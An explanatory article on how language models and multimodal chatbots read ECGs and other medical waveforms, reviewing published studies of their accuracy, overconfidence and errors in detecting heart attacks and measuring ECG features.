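# Language Models on Medical Waveforms: Plausible but Unreliable Outputs and How to Catch Them

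## Medical waveforms and how language models read them

A medical waveform is a body signal recorded as values over time. The most familiar is the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and the photoplethysmogram (PPG) is the optical pulse signal measured by a smartwatch or finger clip. Hospitals have long used dedicated software to measure such signals. More recently, people have begun to give them to language models, which produce text one short piece at a time, and especially to multimodal models, which accept images or signals as well as text.

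The models' reports read well, but many are wrong. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a report that GEM, a language model built for ECGs, wrote from a hospital recording. It gives a heart rate of 120 beats per minute, names the rhythm as sinus tachycardia (fast but otherwise normal), attributes the uneven spacing of the beats to occasional premature ones, and describes the result as "a comprehensive picture of the patient's cardiac status". The reference report for the same recording gives the rhythm as atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, and which can lead to a stroke. Other parts of GEM's report, such as the conduction block, match the reference, and the wrong diagnosis is worded no differently from these correct findings. The report also cites gaps between beats of 188 and 203 milliseconds (ms) as evidence. A gap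 of 188 ms corresponds to about 319 beats per minute, which should have raised doubt about the measurement.

### The electrocardiogram

For a standard 12-lead ECG, a nurse or technician places ten electrodes on the limbs and chest, and the machine combines their signals into twelve "leads", each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. The recording usually lasts ten seconds. Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of deflections: a small P wave as the upper chambers (the atria) activate, a tall, narrow QRS complex as the main pumping chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a broader T wave as the ventricles recover.

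ECG paper normally runs at 25 mm per second, so 1 mm horizontally represents 40 ms. The normal gain is 10 mm per millivolt (mV), so 1 mm vertically represents 0.1 mV. On this scale, the quantities that matter to a doctor are small.

| Part of the trace | What it covers | Usual limit in adults | Size on paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PR interval | Start of the P wave to start of the QRS complex | 120 to 200 ms | 3 to 5 mm |
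| QRS duration | Activation of the ventricles | Wide from 120 ms | 3 mm |
| ST segment | End of the QRS complex to start of the T wave | Roughly level with the baseline; a shift of 0.1 mV can matter | 1 mm |
| QT interval | Start of the QRS complex to end of the T wave | About 440 ms after correction for heart rate; limits vary | 11 mm |

A PR interval above 200 ms suggests slow conduction from the atria to the ventricles. A long QT interval (called QTc once corrected for heart rate) is associated with a higher risk of dangerous rhythm disturbances. Emergency doctors look at the ST segment first because a shift up or down can signal a heart attack.

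All of these values depend on the scale. Enlarging or cropping a picture of an ECG changes the number of pixels in a millimetre, so the reader must recover the scale from the grid or from the calibration pulse, a small rectangle 1 mV high that the machine prints beside the trace. *CardioBench* (2026), a test of language models on cardiovascular care, lists calibration awareness among the skills needed to read a raw ECG, along with comparing leads, analysing rhythm, measuring intervals, recognising shapes and combining the findings. The models scored lowest on ECG reading, where they averaged 17.25 points and the best reached 20.15. Scores on other cardiovascular images ranged from 35.19 to 51.68.

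### Brain recordings and pulse signals

An EEG records the combined electrical activity of many nerve cells in the cortex through electrodes on the scalp. *Large Language Models for EEG* (Babu, Mathew and Vinod, 2025) gives typical sampling rates of 128 to 1,024 values per second for each electrode. An EEG has no fixed sequence like the P wave, QRS complex and T wave of an ECG. Specialists often describe it instead by frequency band, from delta (0.5 to 4 cycles per second) up to gamma (30 to 100). Different bands are associated with different states, such as alpha (8 to 13) with relaxed wakefulness. Doctors use EEGs to diagnose epilepsy and sleep disorders, among other conditions. Blinks, facial muscles and nearby electrical equipment also affect the recording, so any analysis must first determine which parts of the signal are brain activity.

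A PPG is simpler: a small lamp shines into the skin and a sensor measures how much light the tissue absorbs. Blood vessels swell with each heartbeat and change the absorption, which produces one hump per beat. The spacing of the humps gives the pulse rate, and a device with two colours of light can also estimate the oxygen in the blood. Because a PPG records blood arriving in the skin rather than the heart's electrical activity, it has no P wave or ST segment, and a PPG alone can't support any statement about either.

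### Four tasks

People ask models to classify, measure, describe and generate waveforms. A model classifies a waveform by choosing from a fixed set of labels, such as regular or irregular rhythm, and measures it by returning a number with a unit. It describes a waveform in free text, from a sentence to a full report. In generation, the model produces a new waveform, such as an artificial ECG that should fit a written diagnosis.

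A label or a number is easy to check if there is a reference standard, meaning independent evidence to judge it against, such as an angiogram (an X-ray picture of the coronary arteries) or the consensus of several experts. A description is harder to check because it makes many claims at once, and its diagnosis may be correct even when the findings it cites are absent from the trace. It therefore also has to be checked for grounding. A statement is grounded if it rests on the supplied recording and someone can point to the evidence there. A generated waveform has no single correct version, so it needs a different kind of check.

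Scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, list earlier work in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 83% when choosing between two answers, with worked examples in the prompt, and 41% when choosing among six. Blind guessing among equally common answers would score 50% on the first task and 17% on the second, so it isn't obvious which result is more impressive.

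### Four routes from the signal to the model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as vectors (long lists of numbers). A waveform must be converted into tokens or vectors before the model can process it.

The most common way to give a language model a medical waveform is as a picture of the trace. In *Teaching multimodal LLMs to comprehend 12-lead electrocardiographic images*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in PULSE, an open model they trained on over a million ECG images paired with questions and answers. The software cuts a large picture into sub-images of 336 by 336 pixels and also keeps a view of the whole picture. An image encoder divides each sub-image into 576 patches, in a 24 by 24 grid of squares 14 pixels wide, and turns the patches into vectors. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the format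 that the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted vectors and the user's question to produce the answer token by token.

No step in that chain finds a wave or measures an interval. If the answer includes a PR interval, the figure has to come from patterns in the patch vectors or from another source, such as the text that ECG machines print on the page. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o reported a left axis deviation (a leftward tilt in the heart's main electrical direction) based on the axis value printed in degrees. The researchers expect it would have missed the deviation without that number, though they didn't report testing this. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, cropped their test images to the waveforms, so the model couldn't read printed values.

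Printing and photographing an ECG can also make a model perform worse. When Liu and colleagues did this with 150 ECGs, PULSE's accuracy fell from 96% to 92% on one dataset. On another, its F1 score, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms, fell from 59.0 to 47.8. They call the loss modest, but the drop on the second dataset seems larger than that.

The second route uses the recorded samples instead of a picture. The signal encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or recording into vectors for the language model. In PULSE its input is pixels, and here it is the measured voltages. A hospital ECG at 500 samples per second has a value every 2 ms, far finer than any printout. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 100 samples per second for one such model, OpenTSLM, and even at that rate a normal QRS complex spans eight to ten values.

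A signal encoder in a model's design is weak evidence that the samples shape its answers. Jin and colleagues' ECG-R1 takes both the samples and a picture of the waveform, each through its own encoder and projector. With ordinary training, it scored 81.99 for diagnosis accuracy when it had both inputs, but 36.77 with only the samples. When the researchers withheld one of the two inputs at random during training, the samples-only score rose to 77.91, while the score with both inputs fell by 1.7 points.

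Liu and colleagues also compared the two routes using the same training data and the same language model, and the image encoder did better on every task. However, their signal encoder started from random values, while the image encoder had already been trained on a huge number of ordinary pictures. The image encoder's advantage may come more from that earlier training than from using pictures instead of signals.

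The third route is to write the samples out as numbers in the prompt. In principle this preserves the whole signal, but a ten-second, 12-lead recording at 500 samples per second holds 60,000 values, most of which take several tokens each, and general-purpose models were probably trained on little text of this kind. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, gave ECGs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both as plots and as raw numbers. Across four tasks, its final answers were right in 20 to 22% of cases from the plots and in 14 to 18% from the numbers. But when it named hospital diagnoses, 66% of the individual findings it cited from the numbers matched the signal, compared with 56% from the plots.

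In the fourth route the language model never has to read the trace. It calls measurement software and writes its answer around the results. The program that Oh and colleagues built to produce reference answers for their benchmark gives a good idea of what such software does:

1. It marks where each P wave, QRS complex and T wave begins and ends in every lead, and keeps a wave only if at least four of the twelve leads show it at the same moment.
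2. From these boundaries it calculates durations, intervals and the height of the ST segment.
3. It applies fixed thresholds, so that a PR interval above 200 ms in most beats becomes the finding "prolonged PR interval".
4. It combines findings into a diagnosis according to rules that three specialists approved.

On a public test set, the program found all the QRS complexes and about 98% of the P waves, but about 6% of the P waves it marked were not real. Even a tiny error by this kind of software can lead to a wrong label when a measurement is close to a threshold. Xu and colleagues, who gave a similar tool to a model that writes code, describe disagreements over a QRS duration of 121 ms where the limit was 120 ms. The advantage is that a person can open the output, see where the software put the boundary and correct it. The language model can still misquote or ignore the numbers.

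### Why an answer can be plausible without a measurement

Jin and colleagues tested a range of models on 2,381 ECGs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, returned analyses that covered what an ECG report should cover, but they scored 31.48 and 13.40 out of 100 for diagnosis accuracy. These scores call for some caution because they come from an LLM-as-judge, a second language model that compares each answer with a reference text. A different judge model gave nearly the same scores, 31.75 and 14.47.

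Part of the explanation lies in training. A language model learns to predict the next token in text that people or other programs have written. For PULSE, training minimises this quantity over many examples:

L = −Σ log p(Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁, Q, I)

Here A is the reference answer, Aᵢ its i-th token, Q the question and I the image. The sum is small when the model gives each token of the reference answer a high probability, given the tokens before it. Every token carries the same weight. In a sentence such as "the PR interval is 160 ms, which rules out a block", most of the words are predictable from the usual phrasing of ECG reports, and only the number and the conclusion depend on the patient. A model can therefore greatly reduce L by learning how reports are usually worded. The image lowers L further only where it makes the next token easier to predict, and no term compares a stated number with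 the trace. The reference texts are also a problem because, as Oh and colleagues point out, language models with no access to the signal wrote many of the explanations in current training sets.

Even when training rewards evidence, the reward can compare a model's explanation with other text rather than with the waveform. In its last stage of training, ECG-R1 earned extra reward for each key phrase from a reference explanation that appeared in its own. The references drew on measured features of the ECG, so the signal influenced the reward only indirectly.

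In two of the four published examples of ECG-R1's output, the model reports a normal corrected QT interval of "approximately 440 ms". A third output cites 440 ms as the limit of normal. The reference report for one of the two recordings lists a prolonged QT interval. Four examples prove little, and 440 ms may well be right for the other patient, but we would expect a model trained this way to give a familiar number instead of a measurement. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the model has trouble with QT intervals and blame uneven numerical examples in the training data.

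The same tendency affects the evidence a model cites as well as the numbers it gives. Xu and colleagues show an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack from an ECG but cited "deep QS complexes" in support. These complexes are typical of a heart attack, but this trace had none. Once the model has written a diagnosis, the textbook signs of that diagnosis are the most likely words to follow.

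A second part of the explanation is loss of detail in the encoder. Stelling and colleagues, who tested five general-purpose models in March 2026, consider it plausible that image encoders blur the faint, pixel-sized features needed to read the ST segment but keep coarser ones such as a wide QRS complex. Consistent with this, the models were right on QRS width in 66.2 to 90.8% of answers and on the ST segment and T wave in only 20.0 to 41.5%. But the models chose between two labels for QRS width and among five for the ST segment and T wave, so the experiment can't isolate the encoder's effect.

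An illustrative calculation, not based on any particular product, shows how coarse image patches can be relative to the features of an ECG. A ten-second strip at 25 mm per second is 250 mm long, so in a picture 1,000 pixels wide, 1 mm is 4 pixels. A patch 14 pixels wide covers 3.5 mm, or 140 ms. The limit for a normal QRS complex is 120 ms, so the whole complex can fit inside one patch. The difference between a QRS duration of 110 ms and one of 130 ms is two pixels, and an ST shift of 1 mm is four pixels high. If the software shrinks the picture to 336 pixels wide instead of cutting it up, a patch covers about 417 ms, or half a heartbeat at 72 beats per minute.

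This makes fine measurement hard but not impossible, because detail smaller than a patch can survive encoding. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours holds 588 values, and the encoder in PULSE turns it into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which is large enough to keep all the detail. Whether the encoder does keep it depends on whether such detail was useful during training, and general image encoders learned mostly from photographs with captions. PULSE is some evidence that training can overcome this difficulty. With 14-pixel patches, it scored 81.4% on a set of ECGs from a source it had not trained on, compared with 49.2% for GPT-4o.

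Third, common findings are a good guess. Most ECGs in most collections have a regular rhythm and a narrow QRS complex, so a report that states both will usually be right about both, regardless of how the model used the image. The majority-class baseline measures this effect as the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the test by Stelling and colleagues, 11 of the 13 ECGs had a regular rhythm, so always answering "regular" scores 84.6%. Averaged over the six labelling tasks, the baseline was 75.6%, while the best of the five models reached 64.9%. The models were clearly not just answering "normal" throughout, since that would have scored higher. But the baseline explains why a report can contain many true statements without showing that the model used the recording.

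### Measures of accuracy, confidence and consistency

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test correctly clears. Occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack caused by an acutely blocked coronary artery. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 flagged 13 of 24 ECGs from patients with OMI, a sensitivity of 54%. It cleared 11 of the 12 other ECGs, a specificity of 92%.

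Sensitivity and specificity mean little on their own. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 97% of heart attacks, but its specificity was only 6% because it flagged nearly every image as a heart attack. Its overall accuracy was 29.6%, whereas answering "no heart attack" for all 928 images would have been right 74% of the time.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, so a model that scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

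Fleiss' kappa measures how much repeated answers agree beyond what chance would give. If P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), so 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement and values above 0.80 as almost perfect. Kappa can mislead when one answer dominates. For example, if repeated runs agree 90% of the time, but nearly all the answers are "regular" and chance alone would give 85% agreement, kappa is only 0.33 even though the answers hardly vary. Kappa also doesn't measure correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answers on every run can score 1.

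## Confident wrong diagnoses: chatbots reading ECGs of suspected heart attacks

When a coronary artery closes, the heart muscle it supplies starts to die, and doctors have little time to reopen the artery. Current guidelines recommend an ECG within 10 minutes of first medical contact and, in a classic heart attack, an open artery within 90 minutes. If whoever reads that first ECG misses an occlusion, the patient loses heart muscle while treatment is delayed. A false alarm activates the hospital's catheterisation team and may put the patient through an unnecessary invasive procedure.

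A heart attack that raises the ST segment is an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), and the traditional criteria for it specify in millimetres how far the segment must rise. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, published in August 2026, Akar, Kokulu and Sert cite evidence that these criteria identify only about 43% of acute occlusions. Many researchers therefore now prefer the wider category of occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), which includes occlusions without the classic elevation. As a result, researchers testing a chatbot may ask it about STEMI but score its answer against OMI.

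### Thirty-six ECGs with a known answer

Akar and colleagues used 36 ECGs from patients whom doctors had sent for emergency angiography. The angiogram showed an acute occlusion or clearly reduced flow in 24 of them and no culprit lesion in the other 12. In February 2026, the researchers gave the ECGs to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, five emergency medicine specialists and five residents training in that specialty. They also tested Queen of Hearts, a neural network that Powerful Medical trained to detect acute occlusions in pictures of ECGs.

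The researchers told the doctors and chatbots only that the patient had a moderate risk of acute coronary syndrome, the umbrella term for heart attacks and related emergencies. They gave no age, sex or symptoms. Each chatbot had to summarise the ECG, answer yes or no, and state its confidence from 0 to 100%. Because chatbot answers can vary, the researchers gave each chatbot every ECG five times in separate chats and used the majority answer. They also used the majority answer from the five doctors in each group. Queen of Hearts always gives the same output for the same picture, so they ran it once on each ECG.

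| Reader | Occlusions found (of 24) | Missed | False alarms (of 12) | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 1 | 4 | 95.8% (78.9–99.9) | 66.7% (34.9–90.1) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 11 | 1 | 54.2% (32.8–74.4) | 91.7% (61.5–99.8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 10 | 6 | 58.3% (36.6–77.9) | 50.0% (21.1–78.9) |
| Specialists | 16 | 8 | 1 | 66.7% (44.7–84.4) | 91.7% (61.5–99.8) |
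| Residents | 15 | 9 | 6 | 62.5% (40.6–81.2) | 50.0% (21.1–78.9) |

The 95% confidence intervals give, roughly, the range of true values that fit the data. They are very wide because the sample is small.

The firmest result is that Queen of Hearts was significantly more sensitive than every other reader (p-values from 0.004 to 0.016). The statistical test uses only the ECGs that one reader got right and the other got wrong. For ChatGPT, the test gives a p-value of 0.006 if Queen of Hearts found all 11 occlusions that ChatGPT missed and ChatGPT found the one that Queen of Hearts missed.

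Many of the other differences could be due to chance. Queen of Hearts was right on 86.1% of the ECGs, compared with 75.0% for the specialists and 66.7% for ChatGPT, but neither gap was significant (p = 0.344 and 0.144). Its lead over Gemini, which was right on 55.6%, was significant (p = 0.003). The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure. Even the difference between one false alarm and six wasn't significant, with a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

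Two-thirds of the patients had an occlusion, so a reader who always answered "yes" would have been right on 66.7% of the ECGs, the same accuracy as ChatGPT and better than Gemini. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT, because always answering "yes" gives a doctor no information, while 13 of ChatGPT's 14 positive diagnoses were correct. A fairer measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Queen of Hearts scored 0.96, ChatGPT 0.81 and Gemini 0.62. Gemini's interval runs from 0.40 to 0.83, so its result is compatible with guessing.

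Some of the misses may come from the wording of the question. The researchers asked whether there was an acute occlusion "causing a STEMI", a phrase they kept from an earlier study by McCabe and colleagues to allow comparison. But they counted every occlusion that the angiogram showed, whether or not the ECG met the STEMI criteria. A reader who applied those criteria strictly would have answered "no" for some patients with occlusions, and those answers would have counted as misses. The doctors had the same problem, but Queen of Hearts had been trained to detect occlusions with or without STEMI criteria.

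The test may also have favoured the chatbots. McCabe and colleagues published the 36 ECGs with their study in 2013, so the pictures and answers may have been in the chatbots' training data. If so, the chatbots would probably do worse on ECGs from new patients.

### 95% confident, right or wrong

Gemini's median confidence was 95% whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. Its mean confidence was 93.9% for right diagnoses and 92.7% for wrong ones. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but far too small to help a doctor decide which answers to trust. ChatGPT's gap was hardly larger, with means of 75.1% and 72.7%, but its overall confidence was closer to its accuracy.

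Gemini's Brier score was 0.400, well above the 0.25 that it would have earned by answering 50% every time. A short calculation with the median confidence shows where this comes from. A correct diagnosis at 95% costs (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025. A wrong one costs 0.95², or 0.9025. By majority answer, Gemini was right on 20 ECGs and wrong on 16:

(20 × 0.0025 + 16 × 0.9025) / 36 ≈ 0.40

Almost the whole score comes from the 16 wrong answers. If Gemini had given the same diagnoses but stated 56% confidence each time, matching its actual accuracy, it would have scored about 0.25. A doctor would then have known how little to rely on its diagnoses.

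ChatGPT scored 0.230, significantly better than Gemini. But someone who never looked at an ECG and knew only that two-thirds of the patients had an occlusion could have scored better, 0.222, by giving every patient a 67% chance of having one.

The earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro was also overconfident. Lee and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence in a heart attack by choosing from a set of verbal levels. The prompt reserved the top level, "definite", for conclusive evidence such as clear ST elevation in neighbouring leads. Gemini chose "definite" for nearly every image, whether or not the patient had a heart attack. GPT-4o chose it for 36% of the patients with a heart attack and 24% of those without one. The study also tested ECG Buddy, a dedicated program, which was 97% accurate. The researchers had a commercial interest in the comparison, because one of them founded and runs the company that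 makes ECG Buddy and three others work there. However, the ECGs are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

A chatbot can also rate a sick person's ECG as certainly normal. In *ChatGPT's Limitations in Athlete ECG Interpretation*, Palermi, Vecchiato and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the ECGs of 2,950 competitive athletes from Italian screening programmes. Full examinations had found cardiovascular disease in 450 of them. ChatGPT had to score each ECG from 0 ("certainly normal") to 100 ("certainly abnormal"). The median score was 0 both for athletes with disease and for those without. ChatGPT gave a 0 to 357 of the 450 athletes with disease, including 56 of the 98 whose ECGs had a red-flag abnormality under the international criteria for athletes.

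No reader could have found all 450 cases, because conditions such as high blood pressure and mitral valve prolapse often leave the ECG normal. But when the researchers counted only the 177 athletes whose disease should be detectable on an ECG, the AUC was 0.52, the same as for the whole group. The prompt also told ChatGPT to output only the number, and ChatGPT might have done better if it could have described the trace first.

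The published counts for this study are not quite consistent. They imply that ChatGPT gave a score of 1 or more to 33% of the healthy athletes and only 21% of the sick ones. The researchers describe this cut-off as the best by a standard formula, but that formula rates it worse than flagging nobody. The exact counts are therefore somewhat uncertain, but either way the scores were close to useless for telling the two groups apart.

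A chatbot's stated confidence can be uninformative because it normally generates a figure like "95%" as text, like the rest of its answer, without looking up how often it was right on similar ECGs. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for models that reason at length before they answer. Higher confidence still went with higher accuracy across the study's question sets, so the failure of stated confidence on ECGs has to be tested separately.

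Good calibration on written questions is a poor predictor of performance on ECG pictures. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which tested models on clinical questions with missing information, GPT-5 was the only model whose confidence was slightly below its accuracy. Yet a model of the same generation rated hundreds of sick athletes "certainly normal". A Mistral model in the same test was right about half the time with confidence close to 100%. Wording that stressed a case's uncertainty didn't meaningfully lower any model's confidence, so asking a chatbot to be careful may not help much. Using a larger model may not help either. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), three families of open models were all overconfident about medical images, and the bigger versions were no better.

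### From 36 patients to 1,000

Two-thirds of the patients in the 36-ECG test had an occlusion, but the share in an emergency department is far lower. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues found OMI in 467 (1.9%) of 24,511 patients with chest pain at five Swedish hospitals (*Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They excluded patients with a STEMI whose ambulances bypassed the emergency department. An earlier study by Hillinger and colleagues, cited by Akar and colleagues, found a fully blocked artery in 5.5% of 2,486 patients.

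Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have an occlusion, and each reader has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the 36-ECG test. Each reader would then find roughly 50 × sensitivity occlusions and raise roughly 950 × (1 − specificity) false alarms.

| Reader | Found (of 50) | Missed | False alarms (of 950) | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen of Hearts | 48 | 2 | 317 | 13% |
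| ChatGPT 5.2 | 27 | 23 | 79 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29 | 21 | 475 | 6% |
| Specialists | 33 | 17 | 79 | 30% |
| Residents | 31 | 19 | 475 | 6% |

In the original test, 93% of ChatGPT's alarms and 70% of Gemini's were correct. Here, where only 5% of patients have a blocked artery, the figures are 25% and 6%, although each model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Gemini's alarm is nearly worthless, because it raises the chance of a blocked artery only from 5% to about 6%. ChatGPT's "no" is also weak reassurance, since 23 of the roughly 894 patients it clears have a blocked artery, which is still a risk of 2.6%.

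The false alarm counts are the least certain figures in this table. ChatGPT's specificity comes from only 12 ECGs, and its confidence interval runs from 2 to 366 false alarms. Those 12 ECGs were also unusually hard to read. The patients' doctors had been worried enough to order an emergency angiogram, and many of the ECGs probably looked like heart attacks. Most people with chest pain have less misleading ECGs, so I expect every reader would raise fewer false alarms in practice.

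Readers could miss more occlusions in the emergency department, because patients with an obvious heart attack tend to go straight to angiography, leaving subtler cases behind. In the Swedish cohort, the STEMI criteria caught only 27% of occlusions. Nyström and colleagues trained their own network, which isn't a language model, and it caught 62% at a specificity of 97.4%. In the example above, that would be 31 occlusions found and 19 missed, with about 25 false alarms. This result can't be compared fairly with those of the other readers, because the patients were different and the network had trained on other patients from the same hospitals. But it shows that a reader can find most occlusions in this setting with few false alarms.

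### A study that found ChatGPT useful

Miranda, Gerardo and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT-Assisted ECG Interpretation Can Help in the STEMI Activation Pathway*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They reviewed 220 activations of a Portuguese hospital's heart attack team in 2025, of which 176 had usable ECGs. They asked ChatGPT 5.0 whether each ECG showed an occluded coronary artery. Angiography had found a severe narrowing that needed urgent treatment in 152 of the patients. ChatGPT answered "yes" for 126 of these and "no" for 20 of the other 24, a sensitivity and specificity of 83% each.

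ChatGPT raised 130 alarms, of which 126 (96.9%) were correct. The researchers report 84.4% for the human comparator and conclude that ChatGPT can offer "practical reassurance" to doctors who aren't sure whether to activate the team. They disclose financial ties, but none with an AI company.

The 96.9% is high largely because 86% of the patients had the disease, so even random alarms would have been correct 86% of the time. Diagnosing the disease in every patient would have been correct more often than ChatGPT, whose accuracy was 83.0%. If ChatGPT had the same sensitivity and specificity in the example of 1,000 patients, it would find 41 occlusions, miss 9 and raise 158 false alarms, so only 21% of its alarms would be correct.

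Miranda and colleagues warn against using ChatGPT to rule out an occlusion, because 26 of the 46 patients it cleared had a severe narrowing. They point out that the high prevalence made its negative answers look less reliable, but don't mention that it also made the positive answers look more reliable.

The comparison with humans is also skewed. The study included only patients for whom staff had already activated the team, so ChatGPT was giving a second opinion. The study has no patients whom staff wrongly sent home or kept waiting. It also has few, if any, patients whose doctors were still undecided, and those are the patients the advice is meant for.

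Even so, a second opinion of this quality could be useful. ChatGPT answered "yes" about five times as often for patients with the disease as for those without. If a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of an occlusion, a "yes" at that ratio raises it to 68%. But the factor of five may not hold for undecided cases, where the ECGs are presumably harder to read. It is also based on only 24 patients without the disease, so the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 95%.

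### Different models and patients, different mistakes

ChatGPT's errors were nearly all misses in the 36-ECG test, but nearly all false alarms on ECGs from patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. *Artificial intelligence versus human expertise* (Silwanis, Eder and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and EKG Analyst, another GPT-based chatbot, on ECGs from 97 such patients. Both chatbots flagged almost every patient, so they caught every complete occlusion and 98% of all OMIs but had minimal specificity. For complete occlusion, ChatGPT had an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing, compared with 0.74 for human experts and 0.85 for Queen of Hearts. EKG Analyst's yes-or-no answers hardly separated the patients, but its scores did carry some information, with an AUC for OMI of 0.63, almost level with the experts' 0.64.

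Kokulu, Akay and Sert (2026) compared 117 patients who had a STEMI with 117 others who had chest pain but no STEMI. Two of these researchers also worked on the 36-ECG test. GPT-5 found 85.5% of the STEMIs, about as many as the cardiologists and emergency specialists, but it raised a false alarm for 45.6% of the other patients, compared with 7.7% for the cardiologists and 13.1% for the emergency specialists. The question and the reference standard were both about STEMI, which may be one reason GPT-5 missed so much less than ChatGPT 5.2 did in the 36-ECG test.

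Inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis) or of the sac around it (pericarditis) can also raise the ST segment. In *Specificity of the Occlusion Myocardial Infarction-Trained PMcardio "Queen of Hearts" AI-ECG*, Bennar, Garin and colleagues (2026) used ECGs from 242 patients with these conditions, none of whom had an occlusion. Queen of Hearts correctly ruled out an occlusion in 95.0% of them, the European STEMI criteria in 78.1%, and the three chatbots in between 26.9% and 70.2%. Powerful Medical, which makes Queen of Hearts, gives the figure for each chatbot in a summary with the same title (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 was correct for 70.2% of patients, ChatGPT 5.2 for 62.4% and Gemini 3 for 26.9%, which amounts to about 72, 91 and 177 false alarms respectively.

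This study doesn't measure how many occlusions any of them would miss, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Queen of Hearts cleared only 8 of 12 patients in the 36-ECG test, so its specificity varies with the patients too.

Powerful Medical has an obvious interest in these comparisons, and it promotes both this study and the cardiac arrest study on its website. Gemini also flagged more ECGs than ChatGPT in a study that did not include Queen of Hearts. Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, gave 264 children's ECGs to free versions of the chatbots and asked whether the findings were clinically significant. Of the 22 children with urgent rhythm disturbances, ChatGPT missed 9 and Gemini missed none. But Gemini also flagged 169 of the other 242 children, twice as many as ChatGPT.

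| Study | Patients and target | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akar and colleagues | 36 sent for emergency angiography; OMI | ChatGPT 5.2 | 54% | 92% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 50% |
| Lee and colleagues | 928 ECGs; heart attack | GPT-4o | 36% | 76% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 6% |
| Saraç and colleagues | 264 children; any significant abnormality | GPT-5.2 | 48% | 77% |
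| | | Gemini 3 | 80% | 37% |
| Bennar and colleagues | 242 with heart inflammation; OMI | ChatGPT 5.2 | No cases | 62% |
| | | Gemini 3 | No cases | 27% |
| Silwanis and colleagues | 97 after cardiac arrest; OMI | ChatGPT | 98% | Minimal |
| Kokulu and colleagues | 234 with chest pain; STEMI | GPT-5 | 86% | 54% |
| Miranda and colleagues | 176 team activations; severe narrowing | ChatGPT 5.0 | 83% | 83% |
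| Palermi and colleagues | 2,950 athletes; any cardiovascular disease | ChatGPT-5 | 21% | 67% |

Gemini had lower specificity than ChatGPT in all four studies that gave both chatbots the same ECGs. This difference between the product lines looks stable, at least for versions up to early 2026. ChatGPT's results are harder to predict, ranging from flagging almost everyone after a cardiac arrest to giving most sick athletes a score of 0.

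These studies used different versions, questions and diseases, so there are several possible explanations. One is that the description of the patient affects the answer more than the trace does. The athlete prompt began by telling ChatGPT that the ECG belonged to an athlete, which suggests a healthy young person. In the cardiac arrest study, the researchers considered it a disadvantage that Queen of Hearts had no information about the arrest, so the chatbots probably did have it. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a chatbot the same ECG several times with different patient descriptions.

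## Wrong heart rates, intervals and findings read from ordinary ECGs

Questions about ordinary ECGs can each concern a single feature, such as the heart rate, the spacing of the beats or the width of the QRS complex. Wrong answers to them are therefore more informative than wrong yes-or-no answers about a heart attack, like those in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, which don't show which part of the reading failed.

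### Heart rates off by 15 to 47 beats per minute

In March 2026, Stelling and colleagues asked five chatbots about seven features of 13 ECGs. They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Each chatbot received every ECG five times, each time in a new chat, so it gave 65 answers per feature. It had to choose from fixed labels for six of the features and give a number for the seventh, heart rate.

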